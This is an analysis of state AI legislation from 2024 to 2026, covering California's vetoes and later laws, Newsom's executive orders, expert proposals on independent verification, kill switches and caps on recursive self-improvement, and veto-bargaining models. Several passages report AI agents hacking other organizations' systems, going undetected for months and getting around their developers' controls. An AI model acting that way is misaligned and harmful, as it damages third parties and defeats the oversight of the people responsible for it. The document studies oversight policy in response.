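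### Automated decisions at work

SB 7, which Senator Jerry McNerney called the "No Robo Bosses Act", would have prohibited employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. It would also have required employers to notify workers in writing about the systems used to make decisions about them.

In his veto message, Newsom accepted that these systems could harm workers but objected to the notices, which he thought would burden businesses using even harmless tools. He also wanted to see how well the state's new privacy regulations on automated decisions worked before adding a statute. The first objection had some force, since employers would have had to send notices about software that schedules shifts as well as software that recommends dismissals, but it did not apply to having a person review a firing.

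Newsom signed that part of the idea into law on September 30, 2026. SB 947 prohibits employers from relying only on AI to discipline or fire a worker, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). The announcement also says employers must disclose when an AI system has caused a mass layoff, relocation or termination, but it does not mention a general duty to tell workers about every automated tool.

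How much SB 947 protects workers will depend on what counts as human review. A manager who approves 200 dismissals in an afternoon because a program recommended them has technically made each decision. The rule could prevent mistakes if the manager has to look at the evidence and can reject the recommendation.

Newsom signed two workplace surveillance bills the same day, AB 1331 and AB 1883, and issued a signing message with each. One of the new protections bans employers from using surveillance tools in workplace bathrooms.

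The politics had changed more than the central idea. Newsom had vetoed union-backed bills on autonomous trucks in 2023 and 2024, and then SB 7. In May 2026 he issued an executive order to prepare workers and businesses for disruption from AI. By September, Lorena Gonzalez, president of the state's labor federation, was praising him for signing four "first-in-the-nation bills" on AI at work. CalMatters reported that labor still got only some of what it had demanded that year. As a Democrat expected to run for president, Newsom had good reason to want union support, though he had the same reason when he vetoed SB 7.

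### Children and chatbots

AB 1064, written by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have regulated companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. It would have barred companies from offering one to a child if the chatbot was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or having sexual conversations.

Newsom feared that the bill could amount to a ban on minors using these products. A language model can produce almost any text, so a company would have struggled to show that its chatbot was not foreseeably capable of a harmful reply. Supporters could answer that a company that cannot show this should not sell companion chatbots to children. Both arguments depend on how strictly courts would have interpreted "foreseeably".

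The same day, Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 243, which required operators of companion chatbots to adopt procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors to take breaks. He also promised to work with legislators on another children's bill in 2026. Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group behind AB 1064, still proposed a ballot measure, which voters could have approved without the governor's signature. OpenAI proposed a rival measure, and the two organizations merged their proposals in January 2026.

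Newsom signed 13 bills on children's use of social media and AI at his first signing ceremony that September, according to CalMatters' *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law* (2026). One bars social media companies from giving teenagers under 16 "addictive" features such as infinite scroll. Another makes companies liable if they fail to protect a child from harm. Other measures in that session restricted chatbots.

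The ban on infinite scroll avoids the difficulty Newsom saw in AB 1064, because a company can remove one feature and keep serving teenagers. The liability law leaves companies to decide how to prevent harm and makes them pay if they fail. That could still lead a cautious company to exclude children, the result Newsom had said he wanted to avoid.

He no longer talked mainly about preserving access. At the ceremony, he said "parents can't compete" with the engineering and algorithms behind these products.

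### Two laws on checking AI systems

McNerney and Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the vetoed bills, also wrote the two 2026 laws that matter most for outside checks on AI. McNerney's SB 813 creates a system for certifying independent verification organizations, outside bodies that assess models and systems for safety risks. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, who check whether systems comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Newsom signed both in September.

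A verification organization might examine whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, while an auditor might examine whether a company had followed a disclosure law. The verifier's task is harder because nobody has a complete list of dangerous abilities to test for, and a model can pass today's tests and still be dangerous.

According to the governor's office, the laws set rules for auditors but do not require every frontier developer to hire one. SB 1047, by contrast, would have required annual audits and directed a state agency to write rules for them. Certifying auditors first has a practical advantage, since a mandatory audit is of little use if anyone can call themselves an auditor. But until another law requires verification, a developer that fears the result can decline it.

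Another bill that Newsom signed on September 30, AB 1864, addresses biological weapons without regulating AI models. The governor's office said it would require companies that make DNA to order, and those that make the equipment, to follow safety guidelines, verify their customers and check the genetic material they send out. This fits Newsom's 2024 argument that a frontier model's size should not be the only trigger for regulation, because the danger of a DNA order does not depend on the size of the model used to design it, or on whether a model was used at all.

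### What Newsom ordered in September

Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 on September 18, 2026, after a summer in which AI agents broke into other organizations' systems. In the order's preamble, the California Governor's Office cited agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases "undetected for months", and apparent attempts to use AI products to create biological weapons. Newsom also argued for stronger laws in the order, repeating the count of leading AI companies based in California that he had used in his 2024 veto message for SB 1047 when warning against a badly designed law.

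Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, described the order as reviving parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed. But the order revived them only as questions to study. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) noted that the order did not yet require a shutoff. Newsom could not impose one on companies by order alone, so he instructed state agencies instead.

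The firm instructions concerned the two new laws. The Government Operations Agency must publish its criteria for verification organizations, and explain how to apply, by May 1, 2027. It must complete the corresponding preparations for auditors by December 1, 2027. Newsom presented these dates as a major acceleration, but both fall after he leaves office, so his successor's administration will have to meet them. Developers will probably not be able to hire a state-certified verifier before mid-2027.

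The agency also had until November 16, 2026 to consult national experts and advise Newsom on changing state law. He asked about four ideas:

- Placing verification organizations inside the laboratories of large frontier developers for regular audits
- Having outsiders verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies must file
- Requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with continuing checks that it works
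- Widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include more cases in which developers lose control of a model

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026) described a proposal for outsiders to write companies' safety plans, but the order itself referred only to verifying them. The difference matters because someone who writes a plan is in a poor position to judge later whether it was good enough.

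Newsom also asked Congress and President Trump to adopt California's framework, or to treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling". When he signed SB 53 a year earlier, he had offered to align California's law with federal standards that were at least as strong. A federal floor would give developers less certainty than such alignment would, because each state could still add its own requirements.

On September 30, Newsom issued a second order, N-10-26, which declared that California would keep using the term "artificial intelligence". He was responding to Trump's order of the day before, which had renamed the technology "super intelligence" and, like Newsom's, did nothing to improve safety.

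### What the experts recommended in November

The state published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on November 18. The Government Operations Agency developed it with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive; Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI regulation at Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the U.S. AI Safety Institute.

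None of the four had led Newsom's first expert group, which published its report in June 2025. That report did not mention a kill switch, according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*. The first group had been free to set out general principles, while Newsom gave the second specific proposals to assess, so the second report was unsurprisingly closer to a draft law.

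Under the new recommendations, the state would set minimum safety standards. Developers would undergo independent testing while training, developing and deploying their models, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These changes would close the largest gap in SB 53, which lets a company write its own safety framework and later weaken it.

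#### Who would choose the verifier?

*Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters story reprinted by Lost Coast Outpost, lists further proposals. California would license verification organizations and could revoke the license of any that lacked independence or technical skill. The experts also suggested that the state consider assigning verifiers to companies instead of letting developers pick their own.

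There is a good case for having the state assign verification work. Rif Saurous of METR, which had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, told a state Senate hearing in October that evaluators were under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies because they want to be invited back. A verifier assigned by the state could write a harsh report without losing its next customer. But the state would have to know which verifiers were competent and keep them from becoming friendly with the officials who assign the work.

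The experts left the legislature to make the final choice and decide who should pay, but they proposed a surcharge on verifiers' fees to fund CalCompute, the public computing cluster that SB 53 planned but did not pay for. The surcharge might give companies a small incentive to buy less verification, unless the law specifies how much they need.

#### Faster reports of more incidents

Companies would have 48 hours to report most safety incidents, compared with 15 days under SB 53. They would still have 24 hours to report "imminent catastrophic risks", according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). The 48-hour deadline would be shorter than the 72 hours in SB 1047 and in New York's RAISE Act.

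The wider definition of an incident is probably more important than the deadline. A state official had testified in August that the Hugging Face attack did not have to be reported, and a deadline matters only for incidents the law covers. Companies also cannot report attacks they have not noticed, and some of the agents mentioned in Newsom's order went undetected for months. This is an argument for combining incident reports with outside checks on a company's monitoring.

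#### How would a kill switch work?

Under the recommendations, developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut a model down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Johnson (2026) reported in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that the state would use this power when a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Newsweek described several layers of intervention rather than a single on-off switch.

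Parag Amin, a lawyer whom Newsweek interviewed, compared the requirement to making businesses keep fire extinguishers. The comparison fits the first rule well, because a company whose agents are attacking other people's computers will usually want to stop them, and what matters is whether it has practiced. It fits the second rule less well, because a state that can close a building during a fire also needs inspectors who can tell when there is a fire.

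A mistaken shutdown order could do considerable damage, since hospitals, businesses and public agencies may depend on the model, but an official who waits for certainty may act too late. Layered powers would help if they let the state start with something smaller, such as cutting off one group of agents from the internet. The legislature would still have to decide who can give the order, how much evidence they need and how quickly a company can appeal. These orders also cannot recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

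A shutdown order could also strengthen the legal case against California. SB 53 requires companies to publish and report information, but an order to shut down a widely used model would affect customers across the country. Companies or the Trump administration could argue that one state should not control a national service. California could answer that a dangerous system run from the state threatens its own residents, but it would be defending a much broader power than SB 53 gives it.

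#### Limits on AI that designs AI

One proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office describes as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. The experts recommended letting the state cap the development and use of such systems. Companies would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

The concern is that if each generation of AI builds the next, humans could lose track of how new models work, and dangerous abilities could appear faster than anyone can test for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, wrote that he had not expected to find the state "BANNING RECURSIVE SELF-IMPROVEMENT" on page six. His wording is stronger than the official description, because a power to set a cap does not itself ban anything, and officials might choose a high cap or none.

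A cap would be difficult to enforce. Companies already use AI to help with research, and human input can shrink gradually with no clear point where it reaches zero. Computing power is easier to measure than human control, but measuring it does not show who made the important decisions. The disclosure rule therefore seems the more useful first step, because the state could learn how companies automate research before deciding what to forbid. A developer could also avoid a cap by moving the restricted work out of California, though the state could still regulate the resulting model when the company offered it to Californians.

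### How the proposals compare with SB 1047

The legislature had already passed several of the November ideas in 2024. In the table below, the second column gives the terms Newsom vetoed, the third gives the law in force or enacted as of December 2026, and the last gives nonbinding recommendations.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | California law, December 2026 | Recommended, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
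| Companies with full duties | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with annual revenue above $500 million | Also companies with little revenue that invest heavily in AI research |
| Safety standards | Developer writes its own protocol and must take reasonable care | Developer writes its own framework and must follow it | State sets minimum standards |
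| Release of dangerous models | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No restriction | State could require corrective action |
| Outside checks | Independent audit every year from 2026 | No audit duty in SB 53; state will certify verifiers and register auditors | Mandatory verification during training, development and deployment |
| Developer's ability to shut down | Required for models it controls | Not required | Required and independently verified |
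| State's power to stop a model | Attorney general could ask a court for an order | No emergency shutdown power in SB 53 | Officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Within 48 hours; 24 hours for imminent catastrophic risks; more kinds of incident |
| AI that designs its successors | No specific rule | No specific rule | State could cap it; companies disclose computing power used |
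| Whistleblowers | Employees generally | Under SB 53, employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Also contractors and former employees |
| CalCompute | Plan, if funded | Plan, if funded | Surcharge on verifiers' fees |

Together, the recommendations are stricter than SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed. That bill let developers choose their own safety methods and required the attorney general to persuade a judge before stopping anything. Under the new proposals, state officials would write the minimum standards and, in an emergency, could act before going to court. SB 1047 was clearer on one point, because it flatly prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

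Newsom's main complaint in 2024 was that SB 1047 regulated models by their size and cost, not by how people used them. The November proposals do not address that complaint, because they still single out the largest developers and would add research spending as another way to identify them. That addition would fix the weakness in SB 53's revenue test and bring back something close to the spending test that Governor Hochul removed from the RAISE Act.

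By 2026, there was better evidence of the kind Newsom had demanded. An analysis by California State Assembly staff had quoted a warning that early measures might prove unnecessary, while waiting could leave society unprepared. The summer's attacks showed that highly capable agents could get around their developers' controls, and did so without causing the mass casualties that SB 1047 was meant to prevent. But SB 1047 could have produced some of the same evidence earlier, so the attacks do not prove that Newsom was right to wait.

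### Developers, critics and the next governor

*What they are saying* (Governor of California, 2026) collects favorable reactions to the report, so it shows who supported the report but not how much opposition it faced. Some supporters had a stake in it. Andrew Freedman, who called it "a full-throated endorsement" of independent verification organizations, leads Fathom, which had campaigned for them. Hadfield, one of the four experts, had argued for years that governments should license private bodies to oversee AI.

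In the same collection of comments, AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of frontier AI, supported combining state standards with independent verification. It wanted verifiers to watch for steps toward recursive self-improvement before anything else, and urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers. Bullock had expected the kill switch section to be "kind of silly" but found its advice on emergency powers useful. He also warned that the incident reporting rules would depend heavily on details legislators had yet to write.

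Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, said the company was encouraged to see the report move the conversation forward on subjects such as independent evaluation. Cuéllar had co-led Newsom's first expert group before he joined Anthropic. His statement did not endorse a state shutdown power or a cap on automated research.

In August, OpenAI had called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", in a passage Newsweek quoted, and warned that agents could take dangerous actions "that no human directed". By the time the report appeared, California was suing the company over the attack. OpenAI and Google, which had opposed SB 1047, had joined Anthropic, Meta and others in September in signing Trump's accord, which promised outside assessment of their safety controls. This makes it harder for them to object to independent checks in principle, though they can still object to California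 writing the standards or choosing the verifier.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed Newsom's September order as a chance for public discussion (Alajaji, Noble and colleagues, 2026, *EFF Statement on California Governor's Executive Order on AI*). But it argued that the most immediate problems were those already happening, such as biased automated decisions about jobs, rather than "sci-fi scenarios" about rogue superintelligence.

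Members of Congress had made a similar argument against SB 1047 in 2024. By the end of the summer of 2026, agents had already attacked real organizations, so the argument was less persuasive as a reason to ignore loss of control, but it remains a fair warning about priorities. SB 947 adds human review before an automated system's recommendation leads to a worker's dismissal, but the reviewer may not notice that the system recommends dismissing one group more often than another.

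*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that up to June 2026 states had rejected the strictest frontier AI bills and passed modest ones that resembled what companies already did. The November recommendations go well beyond the bills that passed, and Newsom will almost certainly not be the governor who decides on them. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, but the state constitution normally makes them wait 30 days before acting on a new bill, and his term ends on January 4.

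Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, also a Democrat, called the recommendations "a starting point that I will build on". He promised to work quickly with the legislature on safety standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority", and said companies should not "grade their own safety". He did not list a cap on recursive self-improvement, though he left room for further measures if the evidence supported them.

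## The reasons executives give, compared across cases

When executives veto an AI bill or sign one reluctantly, they usually explain why in writing. The table compares ten of their texts from 2024 to 2026. The most common objection, made in seven, is that a bill covers too much. In four texts, executives warn about harm to innovation, and in two they call for one national rule in place of separate state laws.

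Nine of the ten texts concern AI directly. Governor Newsom wrote the tenth in September 2026, when he vetoed AB 1542, a bill to ban the sale of sensitive personal data. The bill would have amended California's main privacy law, according to Consumer Reports' *California governor vetoes bill banning the sale of sensitive consumer data*. MediaPost's *Newsom Vetoes Ban On Sharing Sensitive Data* (2026) reported that the ban covered people's precise locations. Newsom thought this "categorical ban" was "a step too far", according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*.

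| Text | Harms innovation | Too broad | Weak evidence | Existing law suffices | One national rule | Constitutional risk | Cost | Work under way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polis on SB 24-205, signed 2024 | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Newsom on SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Rejected | – | – | Yes |
| Youngkin on HB 2094, vetoed 2025 | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes |
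| Newsom on SB 53, signed 2025 | Partly | – | – | – | Partly | – | – | – |
| Newsom on SB 7, vetoed 2025 | – | Yes | – | Partly | – | – | – | Yes |
| Newsom on AB 1064, vetoed 2025 | – | Yes | – | Partly | – | – | – | Partly |
| Trump's order on state AI laws, 2025 | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Hochul on the RAISE Act, signed 2025 | – | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Newsom on AB 1542, vetoed 2026 | – | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | – |
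| Hochul on A3411, vetoed 2026 | – | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |

"Partly" means the executive raised the point in a weaker or conditional form. For Polis's letter, both of Hochul's texts and the data veto, the marks are based on passages quoted by journalists and lawyers, so a dash may mean only that they didn't quote the relevant sentence. Newsom wrote half of the texts, and most of them concern prominent bills. The texts illustrate a pattern but are not a representative sample of how American executives treat AI legislation.

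Newsom often cites the state budget when he vetoes a bill, but not in his AI vetoes. The California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025) and the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2025) print his veto messages from that October, and at least ten contain the same paragraph about keeping the state budget balanced. He used it against bills on hydrogen fuel, school meals and police license plate readers, but not against SB 7 or AB 1064. AI bills mostly put the work on companies, so they cost the state less. Some of his other reasons appear in vetoes on many subjects. For example, he called a bill on film tax credits "premature" and objected that a ban on certain chemicals would affect too many kinds of cookware.

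### Would these laws have held back innovation?

Polis wanted a final law that "does not hamper development and expansion of new technologies", according to Bloomberg Government. Newsom, Youngkin and Trump had similar concerns. These were reasonable, but the governors' veto messages contained little evidence for them. Newsom demanded an empirical analysis of AI's capabilities before he would accept SB 1047, but he provided no such analysis of the bill's effect on innovation.

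Youngkin cited economic figures in the Governor of Virginia's *Governor's Veto* (2025), writing that the state had met its goal of helping to launch 10,000 startups and had gained thousands of technology jobs. These figures show that Virginia's economy was doing well before HB 2094, but not how much the bill would have harmed it.

The best-known estimate of the Virginia bill's cost to AI developers is nearly $30 million, from a National Law Review article on the veto. The figure does not appear in Youngkin's message, so it should not be treated as his estimate. The article does not say who calculated it, and it is unclear whether the cost is yearly or one-time. If it is the total for the whole industry, it would come to about $30,000 each for 1,000 developers, or $1 million each for 30.

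The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a critic of the bill, complained in February that nobody had properly analyzed how it would affect smaller companies. That was a good reason to study the question, but five weeks later Youngkin presented the harm as a fact. The bill was due to take effect on July 1, 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Virginia High Risk AI Bill Vetoed*, so companies would have had 15 months to prepare.

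Consumer advocates had the opposite complaint. EPIC's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* warned other states against loopholes that exempt "the very AI systems that the law is meant to regulate". If EPIC was right about the loopholes, HB 2094 was unlikely to stifle Virginia's whole AI industry, though it could still have been expensive for the companies it covered.

Newsom's concern about California was easier to understand, since most of the leading AI companies were there. But a company cannot escape SB 53 just by moving its headquarters to another state. In September 2026, almost nine months after SB 53 took effect, Newsom was still citing his 2024 count of those companies. He would be unlikely to have done so if many had been leaving, though an old count cannot show whether a few had left.

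Most of the predictions are impossible to check because the laws never operated. Newsom and Youngkin vetoed their bills, Colorado repealed its law before it took effect, and the original RAISE Act was in force for only eight days. SB 53 offers the best test so far, but nobody appears to have published an independent measure of its cost to companies or its effect on investment.

### What happened while states waited for Congress?

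Polis and Trump both wanted a national rule. There is a good case for one, because companies release the same models in every state and the federal government knows more about foreign attackers. Newsom agreed that national security required federal involvement. But in his SB 53 message, he treated the lack of federal standards as a reason for California to act, while Polis had used it to argue for restraint.

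Waiting for Congress has achieved little. More than two and a half years after Polis's letter, Congress has not passed a law on frontier models or on automated decisions about jobs and housing. Governor Lamont of Connecticut had shared Polis's worry about separate state laws but signed an AI law in 2026.

States' frontier AI laws grew more alike as states copied each other. The law firm Alston & Bird wrote that the RAISE Act "closely tracks" SB 53. While Hochul was still negotiating, Best Law Firms' *Federal Push for Uniform AI Rules Collides with New York's Rewrite* predicted that matching laws in California and New York would move the country toward a de facto national framework. That would resemble the "One Rulebook" the Trump administration said it wanted.

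States had already copied each other's data privacy laws. By the time of Youngkin's veto, 19 states had passed privacy laws, most of them derived from a framework that Virginia adopted in 2021, according to Pluribus News. Consumer advocates thought that framework was too friendly to industry, so copying can spread a law's weaknesses as well as its definitions. By vetoing the bill, Youngkin also gave up a chance to offer other states a milder model than Colorado's.

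The complaint about a patchwork is more convincing for automated decisions. An employer in Colorado will have to offer human review after an unfavorable decision, while Connecticut's employment rules mainly require disclosure, so a company that hires in both states will need two procedures.

Trump's order could make this problem worse. The federal government would have to sue "state by state", as the New York Law Journal (2025) pointed out, and one court might strike down a law while another upheld a similar one. Companies would then have to follow several court cases as well as several statutes.

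### Did executives later sign something narrower?

An executive who calls a bill too broad implies that a narrower one might be acceptable. The table shows whether each executive described a narrower bill and what happened next.

| Bill | Narrower version described? | What the executive later signed |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Yes, in a list of objections and a later joint statement | SB 26-189, after 24 months |
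| California SB 1047 | No, only a promise to work on the subject | SB 53, after 12 months |
| California SB 7 | Partly; rules should address specific misuse | SB 947, after almost 12 months |
| California AB 1064 | Partly; a new bill should build on SB 243 | Laws on children's use of social media and AI, after 11 months |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, a complete draft | The chapter amendment, after less than four months |
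| California AB 1542 | None reported | Nothing yet |
| New York A3411 | None reported | Nothing yet |

In all five older cases, the executive later signed a law on the same subject. The other two vetoes are less than three months old. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor will probably decide on any new version of the data bill. Assemblymember Vanel, who sponsored A3411, told Campbell he thought he had already worked with the industry to make the bill "flexible enough to accommodate different types of platforms".

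The later laws did not always fix what the executive had complained about. SB 53 kept SB 1047's computing threshold, although Newsom had objected to regulating models by their size. SB 947 came closer to his views because it kept SB 7's human review of firings, which he had been more sympathetic to. He had objected to SB 7's notices and to its restrictions on using customer ratings, which he thought could help employers reward good workers.

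Newsom could have signed SB 7 and asked legislators to narrow it. The day he vetoed it, he signed AB 853, on identifying AI-generated content, and AB 1043, which lets parents set up a device to tell apps a child's age. Companies had practical objections to both. Streaming services and game developers, for instance, argued that AB 1043 did not suit accounts shared by a family. Newsom urged the legislature to deal with such problems in 2026, before the laws took effect. He did not explain why SB 7's notices needed a veto instead.

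### Did existing law already cover the problem?

Before Youngkin argued that existing Virginia laws were enough, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce said that lawmakers should add new rules only if existing laws fell short. It also complained that the General Assembly "has not analyzed whether Virginia law currently applies" to the harms the bill addresses. Youngkin's message lacks that analysis too, since it names areas of law without explaining how they would apply.

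He also mentioned his Executive Order 30 of 2024, which he described as setting safeguards for AI in the executive branch. The order therefore could not replace duties on private employers and landlords.

Newsom was more cautious about SB 7. He wrote that the new privacy regulations he wanted to test first would "partially" cover the use of AI to discipline and fire workers. They would help workers understand how a system used their personal data but would not put a person in charge of the decision.

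Newsom then signed SB 947 in September 2026, three months before companies had to comply with the regulations' requirements for automated decisions. He could not yet know whether those requirements worked, so something else must have changed his mind.

Another of his vetoes from October 2025 shows how this argument can delay action indefinitely. SB 771 would have made social media companies liable when their algorithms spread content that violated certain civil rights laws. Newsom replied that the "first step" was to determine whether existing civil rights laws were sufficient, but he did not ask anyone in his message to find out. He did tell a state agency to publish recommendations when he vetoed a bill on Salton Sea restoration the same day.

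California's lawsuit against OpenAI over its agents' attacks shows that existing law can still be useful. But the attorney general sued after the attacks, and the older laws he relied on do not require a developer to publish a safety plan or report an incident within a set time.

### Are these the real reasons?

Political scientists often treat a veto as a bargaining move. In *Veto Bargaining* (2000), Charles Cameron argued that presidents sometimes reject a bill they find acceptable because they expect Congress to send them a better one. SB 1047 and SB 7 fit this pattern fairly well, since Newsom got a bill he preferred within a year of each veto, but that does not show he planned it. Cameron also studied presidents, who often face a Congress run by the other party, while Newsom's own party controlled the legislature.

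Party only partly explains the objections. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Virginia Governor Vetoes High Risk AI Bill* links Youngkin's veto to the Trump administration's preference for deregulation, but Polis and Newsom, both Democrats, also warned about harm to innovation.

All seven texts that call a bill too broad came from Democrats. The two Republicans, Youngkin and Trump, objected more to regulation itself, so a sponsor would find it harder to satisfy them with a narrower bill. Two texts are too few to establish a rule, though, and Youngkin had almost no chance to sign a later bill because he left office in January 2026, days after the next session began.

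Several executives used arguments that opponents had already sent them or published. In *SB 7 Veto Request* (Choi, 2025), a Republican state senator objected that the bill regulated "even low-risk applications", and Newsom wrote 17 days later that it covered "even the most innocuous tools". Youngkin appealed to existing law after the Chamber of Commerce had done so, and Hochul's reasons for vetoing A3411 resembled those in industry letters. The lobbying may have supplied these arguments, but an executive who independently disliked a bill would probably choose the same ones.

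The evidence about donors is weaker. For Hochul, it is little more than the gut reaction of one of Lapowsky's sources, and her wider record suggests she tries to satisfy both sides. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025) described how she has long balanced policies backed by labor unions against those backed by industry. Around the time she signed the RAISE Act, she also signed limits on government agencies' use of AI and rejected a health data privacy bill.

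Newsom's change of mind on AI in the workplace is the clearest sign of political motives, since he had reasons to want union support, though he may also have become more worried about AI and jobs. His stated reasons still mattered to the bill's supporters, because after writing that he shared their concern about automated firing, he would have found it awkward to reject a bill that dealt mainly with that.

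## How an expected veto changes bills and lobbying

Legislators who expect a veto often weaken a bill before they pass it, so a governor can shape a law without vetoing anything. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal's simple 1978 model of this bargaining helps explain why legislators sometimes gamble on a bill the governor may reject, and why they do worse when the governor can dictate amendments. Research on governors and presidents supports parts of the model, though little of that research covers fights like those over AI bills.

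### The strictest bill a governor will sign

Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, use a model in which the legislature makes a proposal and the executive can only accept or reject it. They put every possible policy on a single line and assume each side wants a result as close as possible to its own ideal.

Suppose a scale measures how strict an AI safety law is, and 0 means no law. The governor wants a law at 3 and the legislature wants one at 8. A veto that legislators can't override leaves the state at 0, which is 3 points from the governor's ideal. The governor will therefore sign anything up to 6, which is also 3 points away. Legislators want the strictest law they can get, so they pass a bill at 6 and the governor signs it.

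The veto has moved the law from 8 to 6, although the governor never used it. This is why Cameron and McCarty warn against judging the veto's power by how often executives use it. But the governor is no better off than with no law, because 6 is as far from 3 as 0 is. The legislature gets all the benefit because it makes the only offer.

Real governors may be less willing to sign. In experiments with the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide some money, and neither gets any if the other refuses. People sometimes refuse low offers even though refusing costs them money. A sensible sponsor would probably aim somewhat below 6, though Cameron and McCarty note that the ultimatum game differs from veto bargaining in several ways.

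### Gambling on an uncertain governor

If legislators knew exactly what the governor would accept, they would never pass a bill that the governor would veto. Suppose instead that they think the governor's ideal may be either 2 or 4. A governor who prefers 2 will sign anything up to 4, and one who prefers 4 will sign anything up to 8. Legislators can pass a bill at 4, which either governor would sign, or risk a veto by passing their own ideal of 8.

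The safe bill leaves legislators 4 points from what they want. The gamble leaves them 0 points away if it works and 8 if it fails. If *p* is the probability that the governor is the more accommodating one, who prefers 4, the gamble leaves them 8(1 − *p*) points away on average. This is less than 4 only when *p* is above one half, so they should gamble only then. Legislators who especially dread getting no law should want better odds. For example, if they judge each result by the square of its distance from 8, *p* has to be above three quarters.

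This gives governors a reason to seem harder to please than they are. A governor whose ideal is 4 gets 4 if legislators believe the ideal is 2, but may have to accept 8 if legislators know it is 4.

A veto is more attractive if legislators might return with another bill. Suppose they offer 7 to a governor who prefers 4. Signing leaves the governor 3 points from the ideal. After a veto, legislators might pass a new bill at 4 next year, or they might give up and leave the state at 0. Ignoring the year's delay, the governor should sign only if there is at least a 75% chance that they will give up. Cameron's research on presidents predicts that vetoes will be more common on important bills, because their supporters are likely to try again.

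Repeated bargaining can also favor the legislature. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) shows that legislators can sometimes start with a weak bill that only a governor who wants very little would sign. If the governor vetoes it, the legislators learn that the governor wants more and can insist on a stronger bill. No AI case clearly fits this pattern. Governor Newsom complained in 2024 that SB 1047 ignored small models, but the bill he signed a year later was weaker.

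### When the governor makes the last offer

New York's chapter amendments reverse the roles in the model. The governor proposes the final terms, and legislators choose between those terms and a veto. If legislators believe the veto threat, a governor whose ideal is 3 can get a law at 3, because legislators who want 8 still prefer 3 to no law. The same governor and legislature would have settled on 6 if legislators had made the last offer.

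The threat may be a bluff, since this governor would rather sign a bill at 5 than have no law. Cameron and McCarty describe a model by Steven Matthews in which presidents can win concessions by threatening to veto bills they would actually sign. Legislators have to decide whether to believe the threat or pass the bill anyway.

Accepting the governor's terms can also make it harder to strengthen the law later. Once the governor's preferred version is law, vetoing a stricter bill keeps that version in place, so the governor has no reason to sign one. *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them* (Bragg and Mellins, 2024) describes a similar problem in New York, where advocates struggle to raise enthusiasm for the missing parts of a bill after the rest becomes law.

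One example is a 2023 law on anonymous company ownership, which New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed after legislators agreed to remove a public database of owners. Reinvent Albany, a government reform group, said it would have preferred a veto, while the bill's Senate sponsor, Brad Hoylman-Sigal, said legislators could return to the subject later. New York Focus' *Here’s Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025* (2025) reports that legislators passed another bill in 2025, after new federal rules threatened to narrow the law, but Hochul vetoed it.

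Refusing the governor's terms is also risky, because the bill may never become law. Legislators rejected Hochul's proposed changes to the Grieving Families Act, and by 2025 she had vetoed versions of it four years in a row.

### How well does the model fit the AI cases?

SB 1047 looks like a failed gamble, because Senator Wiener weakened the bill in August 2024 but not enough for Newsom to sign it. Wiener then wrote SB 53 with the governor's office. The model also predicts fewer vetoes of important bills at the end of a legislative session, when there is less time to pass a better bill. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 two months before the session ended, but he had good reason to expect another bill from Wiener in 2025.

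Hochul's rewrite of the RAISE Act is closer to the case in which the governor makes the last offer, but she did not get everything she asked for. Assemblymember Bores told City & State that the agreement proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". President Trump's order against state AI laws had probably made a veto more damaging to her, so legislators had reason to doubt her threat.

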